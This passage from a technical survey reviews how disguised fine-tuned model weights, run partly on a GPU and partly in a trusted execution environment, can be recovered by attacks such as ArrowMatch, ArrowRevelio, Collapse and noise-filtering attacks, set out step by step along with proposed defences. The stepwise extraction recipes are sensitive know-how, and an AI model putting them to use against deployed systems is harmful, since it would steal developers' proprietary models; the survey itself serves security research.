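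### Fine-tuning barely turns the weight vectors

A weight vector here is one column of a layer's matrix W and holds one neuron's incoming weights. *Game of Arrows* compares each weight vector in three transformers fine-tuned on four datasets with the public model's vectors in the same layer. The table converts the average distances into cosine similarities and angles.

| Fine-tuned vector compared with | Cosine similarity | Angle |
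|---|---|---|
| The public vector it came from | 0.9994 | 2° |
| The next most similar public vector | 0.2001 | 78° |
| A random public vector | 0.0049 | 90° |

The wide gap between the first two rows makes the right match easy to recognise. Unrelated vectors with hundreds of entries are nearly always close to perpendicular. Two random vectors with 768 entries typically have a cosine similarity of about ±1/√768, or ±0.04.

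The researchers argue that a fine-tuned model relies on the general skills of the public one, so training can't change the weights much without losing those skills. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by a matrix of low rank. This second argument is weaker, because a low-rank change can still change the direction of every vector in a layer, as ArrowCloak's mask does. The measurements are better evidence than either argument.

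With all the vectors scaled to length one, fine-tuning moved them by an average of only 0.0238. This small change is all the developer has to hide, since anyone can download the pretrained model.

### Subtracting ShadowNet's masks

ShadowNet, the scheme that lets the GPU help with the correction, protects convolutional networks. For a layer with 64 filters, it generates 13 random masks and adds one of them to each filter. It then gives the GPU the masked filters and the masks, 77 arrays in all, in a secret order.

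*ShadowNet* (2020) conjectured that an attacker could do nothing significantly better than a black-box attack, because so many different sets of original weights could have produced the exposed ones. In its test, an attacker who copied the disguised weights and trained the missing parts did worse than one who used random weights in place of the disguised ones. But neither attacker tried to remove the masks.

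Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, did so by subtraction. With 13 masks for 64 filters, about five filters share each mask, and the masks' values vary far more than the filters' own. The attack takes four steps:

1. Subtract every exposed array from every other one.
2. Keep the results whose values have a variance below 0.01. In these, the mask has cancelled, which leaves either a filter or the difference between two filters.
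3. Discard the differences between filters. Compare each remaining filter with all the filters in the same layer of the public model, and put it in the position of the nearest one.
4. Train the recovered model on a small number of the victim's answers.

Suppose two filters are (0.1, −0.2) and (0.3, 0.1), and the mask (5, −3) is added to both. The GPU holds (5.1, −3.2), (5.3, −2.9) and the mask itself. Subtracting the mask from the first array recovers (0.1, −0.2). Subtracting a different mask, such as (−4, 7), gives (9.1, −10.2), and the large values show that the arrays don't belong together.

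The attack put more than 95% of the filters in the right position. On the small photographs of CIFAR-100, the surrogate for a ResNet-18 network reached 78.51% accuracy, compared with 15.41% for the black-box baseline and 81.63% for an attacker with the unprotected weights. The surrogates could also be used to build adversarial examples. In 18 of 20 combinations of network and dataset, every example that fooled the surrogate in the test also fooled the victim, while at most 27.46% did at the black-box baseline.

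Only the third step uses the public model. That step compares distances, so it would be less reliable if the developer had also rescaled the filters, as ShadowNet does, according to *Game of Arrows*. Comparing directions instead avoids this problem.

### ArrowMatch: matching vectors by direction

ArrowMatch, the attack in *Game of Arrows*, undoes shuffling and scaling as follows:

1. For each exposed vector, find the public vector in the same layer with the highest cosine similarity, and move the exposed vector to that position.
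2. Multiply the exposed vector by the length of the public vector divided by its own length.
3. Train the resulting model on a few of the victim's answers, using less than 1% as many examples as the developer trained on.

Suppose a public layer contains the vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3), which fine-tuning changes to (3.1, 3.9) and (4.1, −2.9). The developer doubles the first, halves the second and swaps them, so the GPU receives (2.05, −1.45) and (6.2, 7.8). The vector (6.2, 7.8) has a cosine similarity of 0.9996 to (3, 4) and 0.03 to (4, −3), so it belongs in the first position. Its length is 9.96 and the length of (3, 4) is 5, so the attacker multiplies it by about 0.502 and gets (3.11, 3.91), which is almost exactly the fine-tuned vector. The attacker takes only the position and length from the public model, and keeps the direction that fine-tuning produced.

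The researchers tried ArrowMatch on five schemes: Soter, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, ShadowNet and Tempo, which scales and shuffles weights. They used 12 combinations of model and task. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy across the five schemes for three of these combinations.

| Model and task | Black-box baseline | ArrowMatch | Unprotected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, photographs of food | 36.25% | 81.83–85.56% | 91.49% |
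| BERT-Base, film reviews | 55.28% | 90.37–91.74% | 91.86% |
| GPT2-XL, film reviews | 66.97% | 94.72–95.18% | 94.95% |

Averaged over all 12 combinations, ArrowMatch reached 1.64 to 1.68 times the black-box baseline, depending on the scheme, compared with 1.70 times for an attacker with the unprotected weights. In the reported tests of the matching step, ArrowMatch put at least 99.98% of the vectors in the right position. Results were similar for models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains two narrow matrices and adds their product to the public weights.

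TSQP resisted the attack slightly better than the others, at 1.64 times the baseline. It is the only one of the five that tries to remove the similarity to the public weights, by training the model to have different ones. But moving the weights too far from the public checkpoint reduces accuracy, and the changes that kept accuracy acceptable in these tests were too small to stop the matching.

The study tested no model larger than GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and dates from 2019. The attack handles each layer separately, so there is no obvious reason why it should fail on larger models.

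### Recovering scales and sparse masks

In the paper that introduced LoRO, Xiong and colleagues describe a separate attack, Model Stealing with Prior, which uses the public model differently for each kind of disguise.

To undo a shuffle, the attack calculates the similarity of every exposed vector to every public one, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to match them so that each position is used exactly once. ArrowMatch, by contrast, could put two vectors in the same position.

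If the developer has multiplied a layer's weights by a single secret number μ, the attacker can estimate μ by comparing the variance of the exposed weights with that of the public ones. Multiplying weights by μ multiplies their variance by μ², and fine-tuning hardly changes the variance. If the public weights have a variance of 0.0016 and the exposed weights have a variance of 0.0144, the ratio is 9, so μ is about 3.

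For a sparse mask, the attacker runs the disguised model on a small dataset and calculates the gradients, which show how changing each weight would affect the model's errors. Anomalies in the gradients help locate the altered weights, and the attacker then retrains only those.

An attacker can also spot altered weights without any training data. Zheng and colleagues cite the GroupCover study's finding that a layer's weights, sorted by value, normally form a smooth curve, and that a partial disguise makes the curve visibly irregular. Song, Xiong and Sun (2026) found in *DistShield* that disguising only critical weights creates unusual clusters of values. An attacker with the public checkpoint can subtract it from the exposed weights and look for changes too large to come from fine-tuning.

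Xiong and colleagues report that the attack reached at least 3.37 times the black-box baseline against earlier schemes. Such ratios depend heavily on the task, so this one doesn't show that the attack is twice as strong as ArrowMatch. For example, the baseline for BERT-Base on film reviews is 55.28%, so even a perfect copy of a perfect model would score only 1.81 times the baseline.

Xiong and colleagues argue that masking every weight would prevent the attack by hiding the original weights' distribution. The attack reached only 0.94 times the baseline against LoRO's low-rank masks.

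### ArrowCloak adds a shared secret direction

The researchers who developed ArrowMatch also proposed a low-rank mask as the repair. Their scheme, ArrowCloak, disguises the columns w₁, …, wₙ of a layer in three steps. It first builds a secret vector v by adding up the layer's own columns with secret coefficients:

v = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + … + kₙwₙ

It then scales each column by its own secret number pᵢ and adds its own secret multiple of v:

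wᵢ → pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

Finally, it shuffles the columns. In the notation of the previous section, the GPU receives

W̃ = (WD + vqᵀ)Π

where D holds the scales, q holds the multiples and Π is the permutation. The mask vqᵀ has rank one.

The following example uses three columns, with v = w₁ + w₂ = (2, 0, 0), and leaves out the shuffle:

| Fine-tuned column | p | q | Exposed column |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | 1 | 5 | (11, 2, 0) |
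| (1, −2, 0) | 2 | 10 | (22, −4, 0) |
| (1, 0, 3) | 1 | 8 | (17, 0, 3) |

The original columns pointed in quite different directions, but the exposed ones all lie within 11° of v.

The TEE corrects for the mask, the scaling and the shuffle as described in the previous section. On an Intel SGX machine, GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds per input with ArrowCloak, compared with 23.3 seconds when the whole model ran in the TEE. A similar split with no protection for the weights took 4.3 seconds.

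The mask reduced the average similarity between an exposed vector and its public counterpart from more than 0.998 to about 0.10, and it reduced ArrowMatch's accuracy to 1.10 times the black-box baseline. On the food photographs, the attack's accuracy was 39.60%, against a baseline of 36.25%. *Game of Arrows* also claims that recovering the weights is as hard as a well-known problem in cryptography, and a later section examines that claim.

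These tests show that ArrowCloak defeats an attack that compares individual directions, but they don't cover an attacker who knows about the mask and looks for it.

### ArrowRevelio: finding the mask and removing it

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, developed such an attack, called ArrowRevelio. It uses the fact that every column in a layer contains a multiple of the same vector v:

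1. **Find the shared direction.** Subtract the average exposed column from every exposed column and take the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ of the result. The first column of U, called û, is the direction in which the columns vary most, and it is very close to the direction of v.
2. **Project it away.** Replace every public and exposed column x with x − (û·x)û. This removes the part of the column that points along û, and the mask goes with it.
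3. **Solve the assignment.** Calculate the cosine similarity between every public and every exposed column after the projection. Use the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total.
4. **Fit the coefficients.** For each pair, go back to the full columns and find the numbers p and b that bring p × (public column) + bû closest to the exposed column. The recovered column is then (exposed column − bû) / p.

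In the example above, the shared direction is (1, 0, 0), so the projection sets the first number in every column to zero. The exposed columns become (0, 2, 0), (0, −4, 0) and (0, 0, 3), which point in the same directions as the original columns once their first numbers are also set to zero.

Suppose the public version of the first column was (1.1, 1.9, 0.1). The best fit has p ≈ 1.05 and b ≈ 9.85, and the attacker recovers (1.1, 1.91, 0), while the true column is (1, 2, 0). The final 0 is correct because it comes from the exposed column. The initial 1.1 is the public value because the mask has covered the true one. In a real layer too, the recovered column always equals the public column along the direction of the mask and keeps the effects of fine-tuning everywhere else.

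### Why the mask is easy to find

Making the mask smaller to hide it would not stop ArrowMatch, because a small mask barely changes the direction of the columns. Even if a mask is perpendicular to a column and just as long, their sum has a similarity of 0.71 to the original column, well above the 0.20 of the next best match. To bring the similarity down to 0.20, the mask has to be about five times as long as the column.

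A mask that large dominates the layer because the columns' masks all lie along one direction, while the original columns spread over hundreds. ArrowCloak's v is also long to begin with, because it is a sum of many columns.

Liu and colleagues prove a bound that makes this precise. Let λ measure the strength of the mask in its own direction (the square of its singular value), and let δ measure the largest effect of everything else. The angle θ between the estimated and the true direction then satisfies

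sin²θ ≤ 2δ/λ

In the layers of three transformers, δ/λ was at most 0.00059, which guarantees an error of no more than about 2°. The largest measured error was 0.032°. Under conditions that roughly held in these models, δ/λ shrinks as layers get wider, so the mask should be easier to find in larger models.

### How much of the model comes back

Liu and colleagues tested ArrowRevelio on six combinations of model and task, using ArrowCloak's published code to disguise the models. The attack recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the columns' positions. Four of the combinations have a standard measure of performance:

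| Model and task | Positions recovered | Victim's score | Recovered model's score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, photographs in 100 categories | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-base, film reviews | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, film reviews | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, outlining growths in medical images | 99.92% | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

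The scores are accuracies, except in the last row, where they measure how well the model's outlines overlap with the correct ones. Agreement is the share of outputs on which the victim and the recovered model match, even when both are wrong. On three classification tasks, agreement ranges from 94.39% to 99.54%, so the attacker has recovered this developer's model, including most of its mistakes, rather than just another model of similar quality.

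The other two combinations used the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuned on pictures of jewellery and on emoji. The attack recovered all the positions. In the published emoji examples, the recovered model generated the same main subject as the victim model, but accessories, backgrounds and outlines differed. On a standard scale of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the images scored 0.61 for jewellery and 0.85 for emoji. This is weaker evidence of a working copy, although small errors in the weights can build up over the many steps of generating an image.

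ArrowRevelio needs neither training data nor the victim model's outputs, so a query limit doesn't affect it, though such a limit would slow down ArrowMatch's final training step. ArrowRevelio took 11.5 seconds on BERT-base.

### More mask directions hide the weights but not the order

The developer can use several mask directions instead of one, which raises the rank of the mask. The attacker then removes several directions, and can tell how many from the singular values, which drop sharply after the last mask direction. In tests on BERT-base, this method found the correct rank in all 72 protected layers, for every rank from 2 to 512.

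The last column of the table gives the arithmetic for the TEE's correction as a share of the arithmetic for the multiplications it protects.

| Mask rank | Positions recovered | Agreement with victim | Cost of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The attacker can still recover the positions because each column has 768 entries. Removing 512 directions leaves 256, which is plenty for telling columns apart.

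Agreement falls because the attacker recovers only the public weights along the mask directions. At rank 512, the mask covers two thirds of the 768 directions, so the recovered weights lack most of the fine-tuning. The film reviews have only two labels, so an agreement of 48.05% is no better than guessing.

But at that rank the TEE saves no arithmetic by using the GPU. At rank 64, where it still saves most of the arithmetic, the recovered model has 90.37% accuracy. The test also understates what an attacker could do, because ArrowRevelio uses no data. Training the recovered model on a few of the victim model's outputs, as ArrowMatch does, could probably regain some of the lost agreement.

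Liu and colleagues didn't test LoRO, but its low-rank masks have the same basic weakness. Zhou and colleagues point out that a mask of rank r in a space of n dimensions leaves the other n − r dimensions of every column exposed. Their attack, Collapse, combines several disguised copies of the same weights to remove the masks, then also uses the public checkpoint. The next section covers attacks of this kind.

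### Exposing only the public weights

A developer who starts from a public checkpoint can also avoid having to disguise private weights. In TEESlice, a design Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, the GPU runs the public model with its weights unchanged, and the developer trains small additional parts, called slices, that run only inside the TEE. An attacker gains nothing by comparing the exposed weights with the checkpoint, because they are the same.

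In 12 tests on image classifiers, attackers reached an average of 1.23 times the black-box baseline against TEESlice, compared with 4.28 times when they had all the weights. The TEE did between 0.27% and 12.48% of the arithmetic, depending on the network and the task. However, the developer has to plan for TEESlice before training. An ordinary fine-tuned model has private information in nearly all its weights, so converting it means training the slices from scratch.

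### When there is no public checkpoint

ArrowRevelio fails if the attacker has the wrong checkpoint. Liu and colleagues gave it an independently trained GPT-2 model with the same architecture as the victim's starting checkpoint. The attack put only 0.09% of the columns in the right position, about as many as a random order would. The recovered model classified 51.83% of the film reviews correctly, which is also close to guessing.

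The attacker can tell when a checkpoint is wrong. After removing the mask, Liu and colleagues compared each exposed column with all the public columns and calculated how far the best match led the second best. The average lead was 0.80 with the right checkpoint and 0.009 with the wrong one. An attacker can therefore try every public model whose layers have the right shapes and pick the one with a clearly larger lead, though this test included only two candidates.

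If the developer trained the model from scratch and never released a version of it, there may be no checkpoint to find. *Game of Arrows* suggests that the simpler schemes, which only scale and shuffle, "may also be viable" in that case. Neither that study nor the one on ArrowRevelio tested a protected model trained from scratch, so this is a reasonable guess.

Some of the attacks' steps would still work without a public model. ShadowNet's masks cancel by subtraction, and ArrowRevelio finds the shared direction from the exposed weights alone. The attacker would then have columns in an unknown order and at an unknown scale, with a small part missing along ArrowCloak's mask. The next layer wouldn't fit this order and scale, as it would in a standalone network, so the attacker would need to learn the original order and scale from another source.

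A developer who releases a smaller or older model only has to worry if the protected model descends from it. But the tests of origin described earlier showed that a descendant can stay recognisable through trillions of tokens of further training. Recognising a relative is easier than placing every column correctly, so this doesn't prove that ArrowMatch would work after so much training. Still, a company that publishes a base model and then trains it further can't safely assume that the public version no longer helps an attacker.

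## What do repeated runs and reused noise give away?

When a developer keeps changing a model's disguise, the attacker can collect several versions of the same weights and combine them to remove masks that would be harder to remove from a single version. In September 2026, an attack called Collapse used this method to recover models almost completely. Reusing a few stored vectors to build noise creates a similar problem, because the attacker can learn which directions the noise takes and filter it out. Two newer schemes mix a layer's columns to prevent such attacks. Nobody appears to have broken either yet, but the published tests are limited.

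### Several versions of the same weights

Some designs replace their secret keys every few runs so that an attacker can't collect many observations made with the same key. Each time the keys change, the TEE sends a newly disguised matrix to the GPU, where the device's owner can save it. LoRO, Soter and ArrowCloak work this way, while TransLinkGuard, TSQP and NNSplitter keep one fixed disguise, according to Zhou and colleagues, who developed Collapse.

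In the (W + S + L)DΠ formula for these disguises, version t of a layer is

W̃ₜ = (W + S + Lₜ)DₜΠₜ

The low-rank mask L, the scales D and the order Π change from one version to the next, but the sparse mask S stays the same in Zhou and colleagues' main experiments.

A low-rank mask hides a column of weights only in a few directions, and the next version's mask usually hides it in different ones. Suppose a column is (2, 5, 7). In version A, the mask changes only the first number, and the GPU holds (9, 5, 7). In version C, the mask changes only the second number and the developer also doubles the column, which gives (4, 16, 14). Neither mask changes the third number, so the attacker can tell from 7 and 14 that C's scale is twice A's. The attacker then recovers the column by taking 5 and 7 from A and 4 ÷ 2 = 2 from C.

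In a real layer, the attacker must first find which columns in the two versions correspond and which directions the masks cover.

### A rank test for matching columns

Collapse matches columns by counting dimensions. The attacker takes k columns from one version and k from another, puts them side by side and calculates the rank, which is the number of independent directions they span. Scaling a column doesn't change its direction. If each version's mask has rank r, all the masks in the two versions together add at most 2r directions. The result is normally

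rank = number of different original columns + 2r

but it can't exceed 2k, because there are only 2k columns. With k = 32 and r = 2, the test gives:

| Original columns in both sets | Different original columns | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 36 |
| 31 | 33 | 37 |
| 20 | 44 | 48 |
| 5 | 59 | 63 |
| 4 or fewer | 60 or more | 64 |

A rank of 36 therefore shows that the two sets come from exactly the same 32 originals, without showing which column matches which.

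The test is useful only if the sets share at least five columns. Two random sets of 32 from a layer of 768 columns share about 1.3 on average, so the attacker would nearly always get 64 and have to draw again. With sets of 80, the average is about eight, and Zhou and colleagues calculate a 94% chance of sharing at least five.

### Lining up two versions

The attacker uses the test to match all the columns of two versions. With k = 32 and r = 2, the steps are:

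1. **Find two matching sets.** Start with sets that share at least five columns. Replace the columns of one set one at a time, keeping each replacement that lowers the rank, until it reaches 36.
2. **Pair the columns within the sets.** Remove one column from each set. If both came from the same original, 31 originals remain and the rank is 35. Otherwise, all 32 originals are still present and the rank stays at 36.
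3. **Pair the remaining columns.** Add one new column to each complete set. If both come from the same original, the rank is 33 + 4 = 37. Otherwise it is 34 + 4 = 38.

For a layer of 768 columns, the last step takes fewer than 300,000 tests, far fewer than the 768! possible orders. The attacker doesn't need the public checkpoint for any of this, but learns only how the versions are ordered relative to each other, not the original order.

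### Finding the masks and filling the gaps

Once the versions are lined up, the attacker can find the masks by looking for directions that unrelated columns share. Suppose again that the masks have rank two. The attacker takes four matching columns from each of versions A and B. These eight columns span four original directions and four mask directions. Another four matching columns from each version span four different original directions but the same four mask directions, so the directions that both groups share are the masks.

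The attacker repeats this with versions C and D, then combines the two pairs as in the example of (2, 5, 7). For each column, the attacker solves 768 equations with only nine unknowns: four amounts of mask for each pair and one relative scale. The solution gives the column without its low-rank mask.

ArrowRevelio loses the developer's fine-tuning in the directions the mask covers. Collapse gets the true values in those directions from another version, since a single version can't provide them.

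Raising the rank r of the masks is a defence that requires a lot of computation. The method needs 6r independent directions, and a layer with 768 rows has enough for r up to 128. At r = 128, the correction for a square layer already takes a third as much arithmetic as the multiplication it protects.

If every version reused the same mask directions, an attacker could not use one version to fill in what another hides. LoRO, by Xiong and colleagues, already does this to a small extent with its shared factors. But if every refreshed mask came from one small fixed set, the attacker could still use the public weights in the hidden directions, as Liu and colleagues did with ArrowRevelio.

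### From recovered columns to a working copy

The attacker now needs the public checkpoint to find the original order and scales, in the same way as ArrowMatch.

The sparse mask remains because it is the same in every version. The attacker looks for weights that differ from the public ones by an unusual amount for their row and column, replaces them with their public values, and trains the model briefly.

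Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on ten combinations of model and task. They used the image classifier ViT-Base and three language models: BERT-Base, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The largest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has 1.54 billion weights. The language tasks were judging film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. Every attacker, including one with the original weights, trained on 1% of the task data. The table shows accuracy when the developer combined all four kinds of disguise.

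| Model and task | Black-box baseline | Collapse | Full access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, images in 100 categories | 68.44% | 90.62% | 90.44% |
| BERT-Base, film reviews | 58.20% | 93.36% | 93.16% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, whether one sentence follows from another | 72.36% | 89.28% | 91.41% |
| Average of all ten | 62.51% | 89.97% | 91.11% |

Collapse averaged between 90.33% and 90.63% against the five published schemes tested. These figures come from single runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. Zhou and colleagues checked each step of the attack in three further runs on BERT-Base. It put every column in the right place, recovered the low-rank masks with 99.97% similarity and found 99.22% of the weights that the sparse mask had changed.

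The results don't show how much the extra versions helped. Three of the five schemes keep a fixed disguise and add no low-rank mask, so recovery there depends mostly on the comparison with the public checkpoint. Even for ArrowCloak, ArrowRevelio recovers a good copy from one version. Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing the keys more often can weaken a scheme. This follows from the algebra, but they didn't compare fast and slow schedules.

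Even if the developer had the resources to add independent noise to every weight instead of using a low-rank mask, an attacker could reduce the noise by averaging several noisy versions, as with VeilNN copies from several devices.

### Refreshing more of the key, or less

If the developer changes the sparse mask as well, the altered weights disturb the rank test. Zhou and colleagues suggest repeating the test on random subsets of rows. A subset with no altered weights gives the normal rank, so a higher rank points to an altered weight. They report no experiment with this attack.

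The attack would probably work for very sparse masks and fail for denser ones. With 80 columns from each version and masks of rank two, the attacker needs at least 85 rows, so each test involves 13,600 weights. If the mask changes 0.002% of the weights, as NNSplitter's does, most subsets contain no altered weights. If it changes 1%, a typical subset contains about 136 altered weights, and almost no subset has none. An attacker with the public checkpoint could still try to match each version to it separately.

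A disguise that refreshes only the order of the data can also leak information. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) attacks KV-Cloak, a scheme that disguises the keys and values a language model stores for earlier tokens. KV-Cloak combines two secret matrices with a new permutation for each block of tokens, and its designers cite the huge number of possible orders as a barrier to guessing. But the permutation can produce only a limited set of disguised outputs for a given input, and the size of that set depends on where in the calculation the shuffle happens. The attack uses this limit to recover the user's tokens. It targets private text instead of model weights, but KV-Cloak's designers make the same mistake of counting orders without checking what each one changes.

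### Noise made from ten stored vectors

TransLinkGuard's TEE adds noise to the inputs of one matrix in each layer to hide how it reorders them. If the noise is completely random and the TEE uses it only once, as in a one-time pad, the owner learns nothing from the result. But measurements by Saini and colleagues showed that correcting for fresh noise is too slow.

The tempting shortcut is to store K noise vectors n₁, …, n_K together with their effects n₁W, …, n_KW. For each token, the TEE picks new random coefficients and calculates

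m = α₁n₁ + … + α_K n_K, mW = α₁(n₁W) + … + α_K(n_KW)

For LLaMA-3 8B, ten stored vectors take up about 0.7 MB per layer, while the matrix takes up 224 MB. With eight requests at a time, the shortcut raised output from 0.5 to 18.6 tokens per second.

The coefficients are new each time, but the noise stays within the K directions of the stored vectors. In LLaMA-3 8B, it covers ten of 14,336 directions.

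For example, suppose the TEE stores only one noise vector. An attacker sends it a vector of zeros twice and gets back (2, 4, 4) and (3, 6, 6), so the noise is evidently always a multiple of (1, 2, 2). The attacker then sends (1, 0, 0) and gets (5, 10, 11). Subtracting 1 leaves a multiple of (1, 2, 2) only if it is subtracted from the third number, which gives (5, 10, 10). The TEE must therefore have moved the first number to third place.

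### Unlocking one layer after another

With K stored vectors, the full attack works in the same way:

1. Send zeros to the TEE slightly more than K times and record the noise it returns.
2. Calculate the K directions of the noise and build a filter that removes them.
3. Send a vector with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere. Filter the result and see where the 1 went. Repeat this for every position.

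This gives the attacker the secret order inside the feed-forward layer, and therefore the original order of the exposed matrix. The TEE also reorders the layer's output for the next layer, so the attacker repeats the procedure there. The attacker learns the order at the start of the model by watching how the device rearranges the token vectors, then uses each recovered layer to recover the next.

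Saini and colleagues measured the time needed to recover the secret order in one layer with ten stored vectors:

| Model | Inputs needed | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

At this rate, the 32 layers of LLaMA-3 8B would take about 3.3 hours. The program used a single processor thread, so an attacker could go faster.

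The reconstructed 8B model scored 82.34% on a test of school mathematics, the same as the original. It ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version, because it no longer needed the TEE. Unlike Collapse, this attack needs neither a public checkpoint nor any training, so a developer who trained the model from scratch would be just as exposed.

Saini and colleagues built the target, which simulates a system like TransLinkGuard and uses reusable noise. The result shows that reusable noise is unsafe, but it doesn't apply to a system that uses each noise vector only once.

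### Why the obvious repairs don't work

Storing more vectors only slows the attack down. The attacker can find K, the number of stored vectors, because the rank of the recorded noise stops growing once it reaches K. In the tests, the attack always failed with fewer than K noise samples and always succeeded with K or more. Mixing a random subset of the stored vectors each time made the attacker collect more samples but didn't prevent the attack.

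TEE memory also limits K. For LLaMA-3 8B, a TEE with 128 MB of memory can hold at most 56 vectors per layer. Covering all 14,336 directions would take about 1 GB per layer, several times the size of the matrix that was supposed to stay out of the TEE.

A TEE could reject suspicious inputs, such as repeated zeros. Saini and colleagues didn't test this, but argue that it would leave the underlying flaw in place. The algebra supports their argument, because an attacker could probably use ordinary text instead. Once the attacker has recorded a few more than 14,336 inputs, some combinations of those inputs add up to zero, and the attacker can find them. The same combinations of the TEE's outputs contain only noise, which is all the attacker needs to build the filter.

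The attacker has to replace the values the GPU would normally send, so checking the GPU's work could expose the attack, but only if the attacker can't tell the tests from real inputs. Soter and TSQP mix test inputs with the real ones and compare the GPU's answers with known results. Soter builds these tests from ten stored inputs, and TSQP uses the same mechanism. Saini and colleagues collected two batches of inputs and calculated which directions both batches spanned. Only the tests had directions in common, so the attacker could recognise them, answer them correctly and tamper with everything else. Collapse uses the same kind of intersection to find masks.

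A real fix requires new noise every time. Saini and colleagues suggest that a trusted server could send the TEE single-use noise with its effects already calculated. The device would then need a network connection, and for LLaMA-3 8B the effects alone would take up about half a megabyte per token, or roughly 500 MB for a thousand-token answer, which removes much of the reason for running the model locally.

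### Mixing columns and rows

Both Collapse and the earlier matching attacks rely on each exposed column coming from a single original column. The column mixing that Zhou and colleagues propose breaks this link, and their full scheme also mixes the rows. It exposes

M_X⁻¹(W + S + L)M_W

and the TEE sends the GPU the inputs XM_X instead of X. M_X and M_W are secret matrices that are zero almost everywhere, so the TEE can apply and undo them cheaply. The GPU's multiplication cancels M_X, and the TEE then removes M_W and corrects for the masks.

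For example, suppose two columns are (1, 2) and (4, 1). The developer replaces them with two combinations and gives those to the GPU. The first column plus three times the second is (13, 5), and twice the first plus seven times the second is (30, 11). Neither is a multiple of an original column. The TEE can recover the first column by computing 7 × (13, 5) − 3 × (30, 11) = (1, 2).

The pairs should be chosen at random. GroupCover instead groups weight vectors by how close they are to one another, and Zhou and colleagues warn that an attacker could use the public checkpoint to guess these groups.

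Across nine combinations of model and task, Collapse averaged 62.23% against the new scheme, about the same as the black-box baseline. One block of BERT-Base took 903 milliseconds with the new scheme and 923 with ArrowCloak, so the extra mixing added little time to an already slow prototype.

Results varied widely around the average. On ViT-Base the attack reached only 0.78 times the baseline, but on film reviews with Qwen2.5-0.5B it reached 66.94%, against a baseline of 51.17%. An attacker would try both starting points and keep the better model. Across the nine combinations, that would give an average of 65.6%, about three points above the baseline. Some of this difference may be chance, since each result seems to come from one run.

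The greater weakness is that Zhou and colleagues used Collapse unchanged. Its rank test and matching step look for single columns, which the new scheme was designed to remove, so the attack was bound to do badly. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim general security. No adapted attack appears to have been published as of early December 2026.

Such an attack could start from the determinant, which is ad − bc for a 2 × 2 block of weights with rows (a, b) and (c, d). The two columns in the example form a block with rows (1, 4) and (2, 1), whose determinant is 1 × 1 − 4 × 2 = −7. After mixing, the rows are (13, 30) and (5, 11), and the determinant is still 13 × 11 − 30 × 5 = −7. Mixing the rows in the suggested way doesn't change it either. An attacker could search the public checkpoint for blocks with similar determinants. It is unclear whether this would work, because the masks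 would disturb the determinants and searching through pairs is harder than matching single columns.

### SLIM: more mixing and fewer trips to the TEE

*SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, ICML 2026) mixes the columns more thoroughly, using Householder matrices, which reflect vectors as a mirror does. For example, the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6) turns (2, 1) into (0.4, −2.2), and applying it again restores (2, 1). SLIM places small Householder matrices along the diagonal of a larger matrix and alternates them with random permutations.

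Repeating the process spreads each column across many others with little computation. If each small matrix mixed four columns, each resulting column would combine four originals after one round, up to 16 after two and up to 1,024 after five, which is more than the 768 columns of a typical layer.

SLIM can also run several disguised layers in a row before it needs the TEE. Its designers report that it is up to 13.8 times faster than earlier schemes and preserves the model's outputs. But avoiding the TEE could help an attacker. If one layer's output goes straight into the next, the next layer's weights have to cancel the mixing, as in a standalone disguise. The attacker can then run that stretch of the model as it is and cancel any secret matrix between two linear steps.

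Any combination of reflections and permutations also preserves lengths and angles, so if SLIM uses nothing else to disguise a layer's columns, the disguise amounts to one large rotation or reflection. *When Shuffling Fails* points out that a single known pair of vectors can't determine a general matrix of this kind. But a public checkpoint gives the attacker an approximate pair for every row of the layer, and standard algebra can find the rotation that best fits them, as MDIR does when it tests whether two models share an origin. The fit would obscure part of the fine-tuning, because the attacker can't tell a small rotation added by training from one added by the disguise. Nobody appears to have published an attack of this kind on SLIM, so its resistance to one is unknown.

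## Why do these schemes lack a security definition, and what would one have to say?

Designers of disguised networks usually test a scheme against a few attacks and report that they failed, which doesn't show what a better attack could do. A security definition would state what the attacker sees and knows, what counts as success, and how often any attacker with limited computing power can succeed. The disguises that rely on a TEE and take little computation fail the standard definition, because the structure that makes the TEE's correction fast is also visible in the exposed weights. For standalone disguises, the problem is that a developer can satisfy a respected cryptographic definition for some networks by publishing the weights.

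### The evidence that designers offer

The number of possible keys, such as the d! orderings in TransLinkGuard or the 2ⁿ subsets in VeilNN, shows only that an attacker can't try every key.

Histograms, which show how often each value occurs in a matrix, are weak evidence too. If the disguised weights have the same histogram as ordinary weights, an attacker can't pick out altered weights by their values. But shuffling a matrix doesn't change its histogram, so even a perfect match doesn't show whether the attacker can undo the shuffle.

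Comparing the directions of columns has a similar limit. *Game of Arrows* reports that ArrowCloak moved the columns' directions 962 times as far as earlier schemes. But this measure compares columns one at a time, while the attack that broke ArrowCloak looks for a pattern across all of them.

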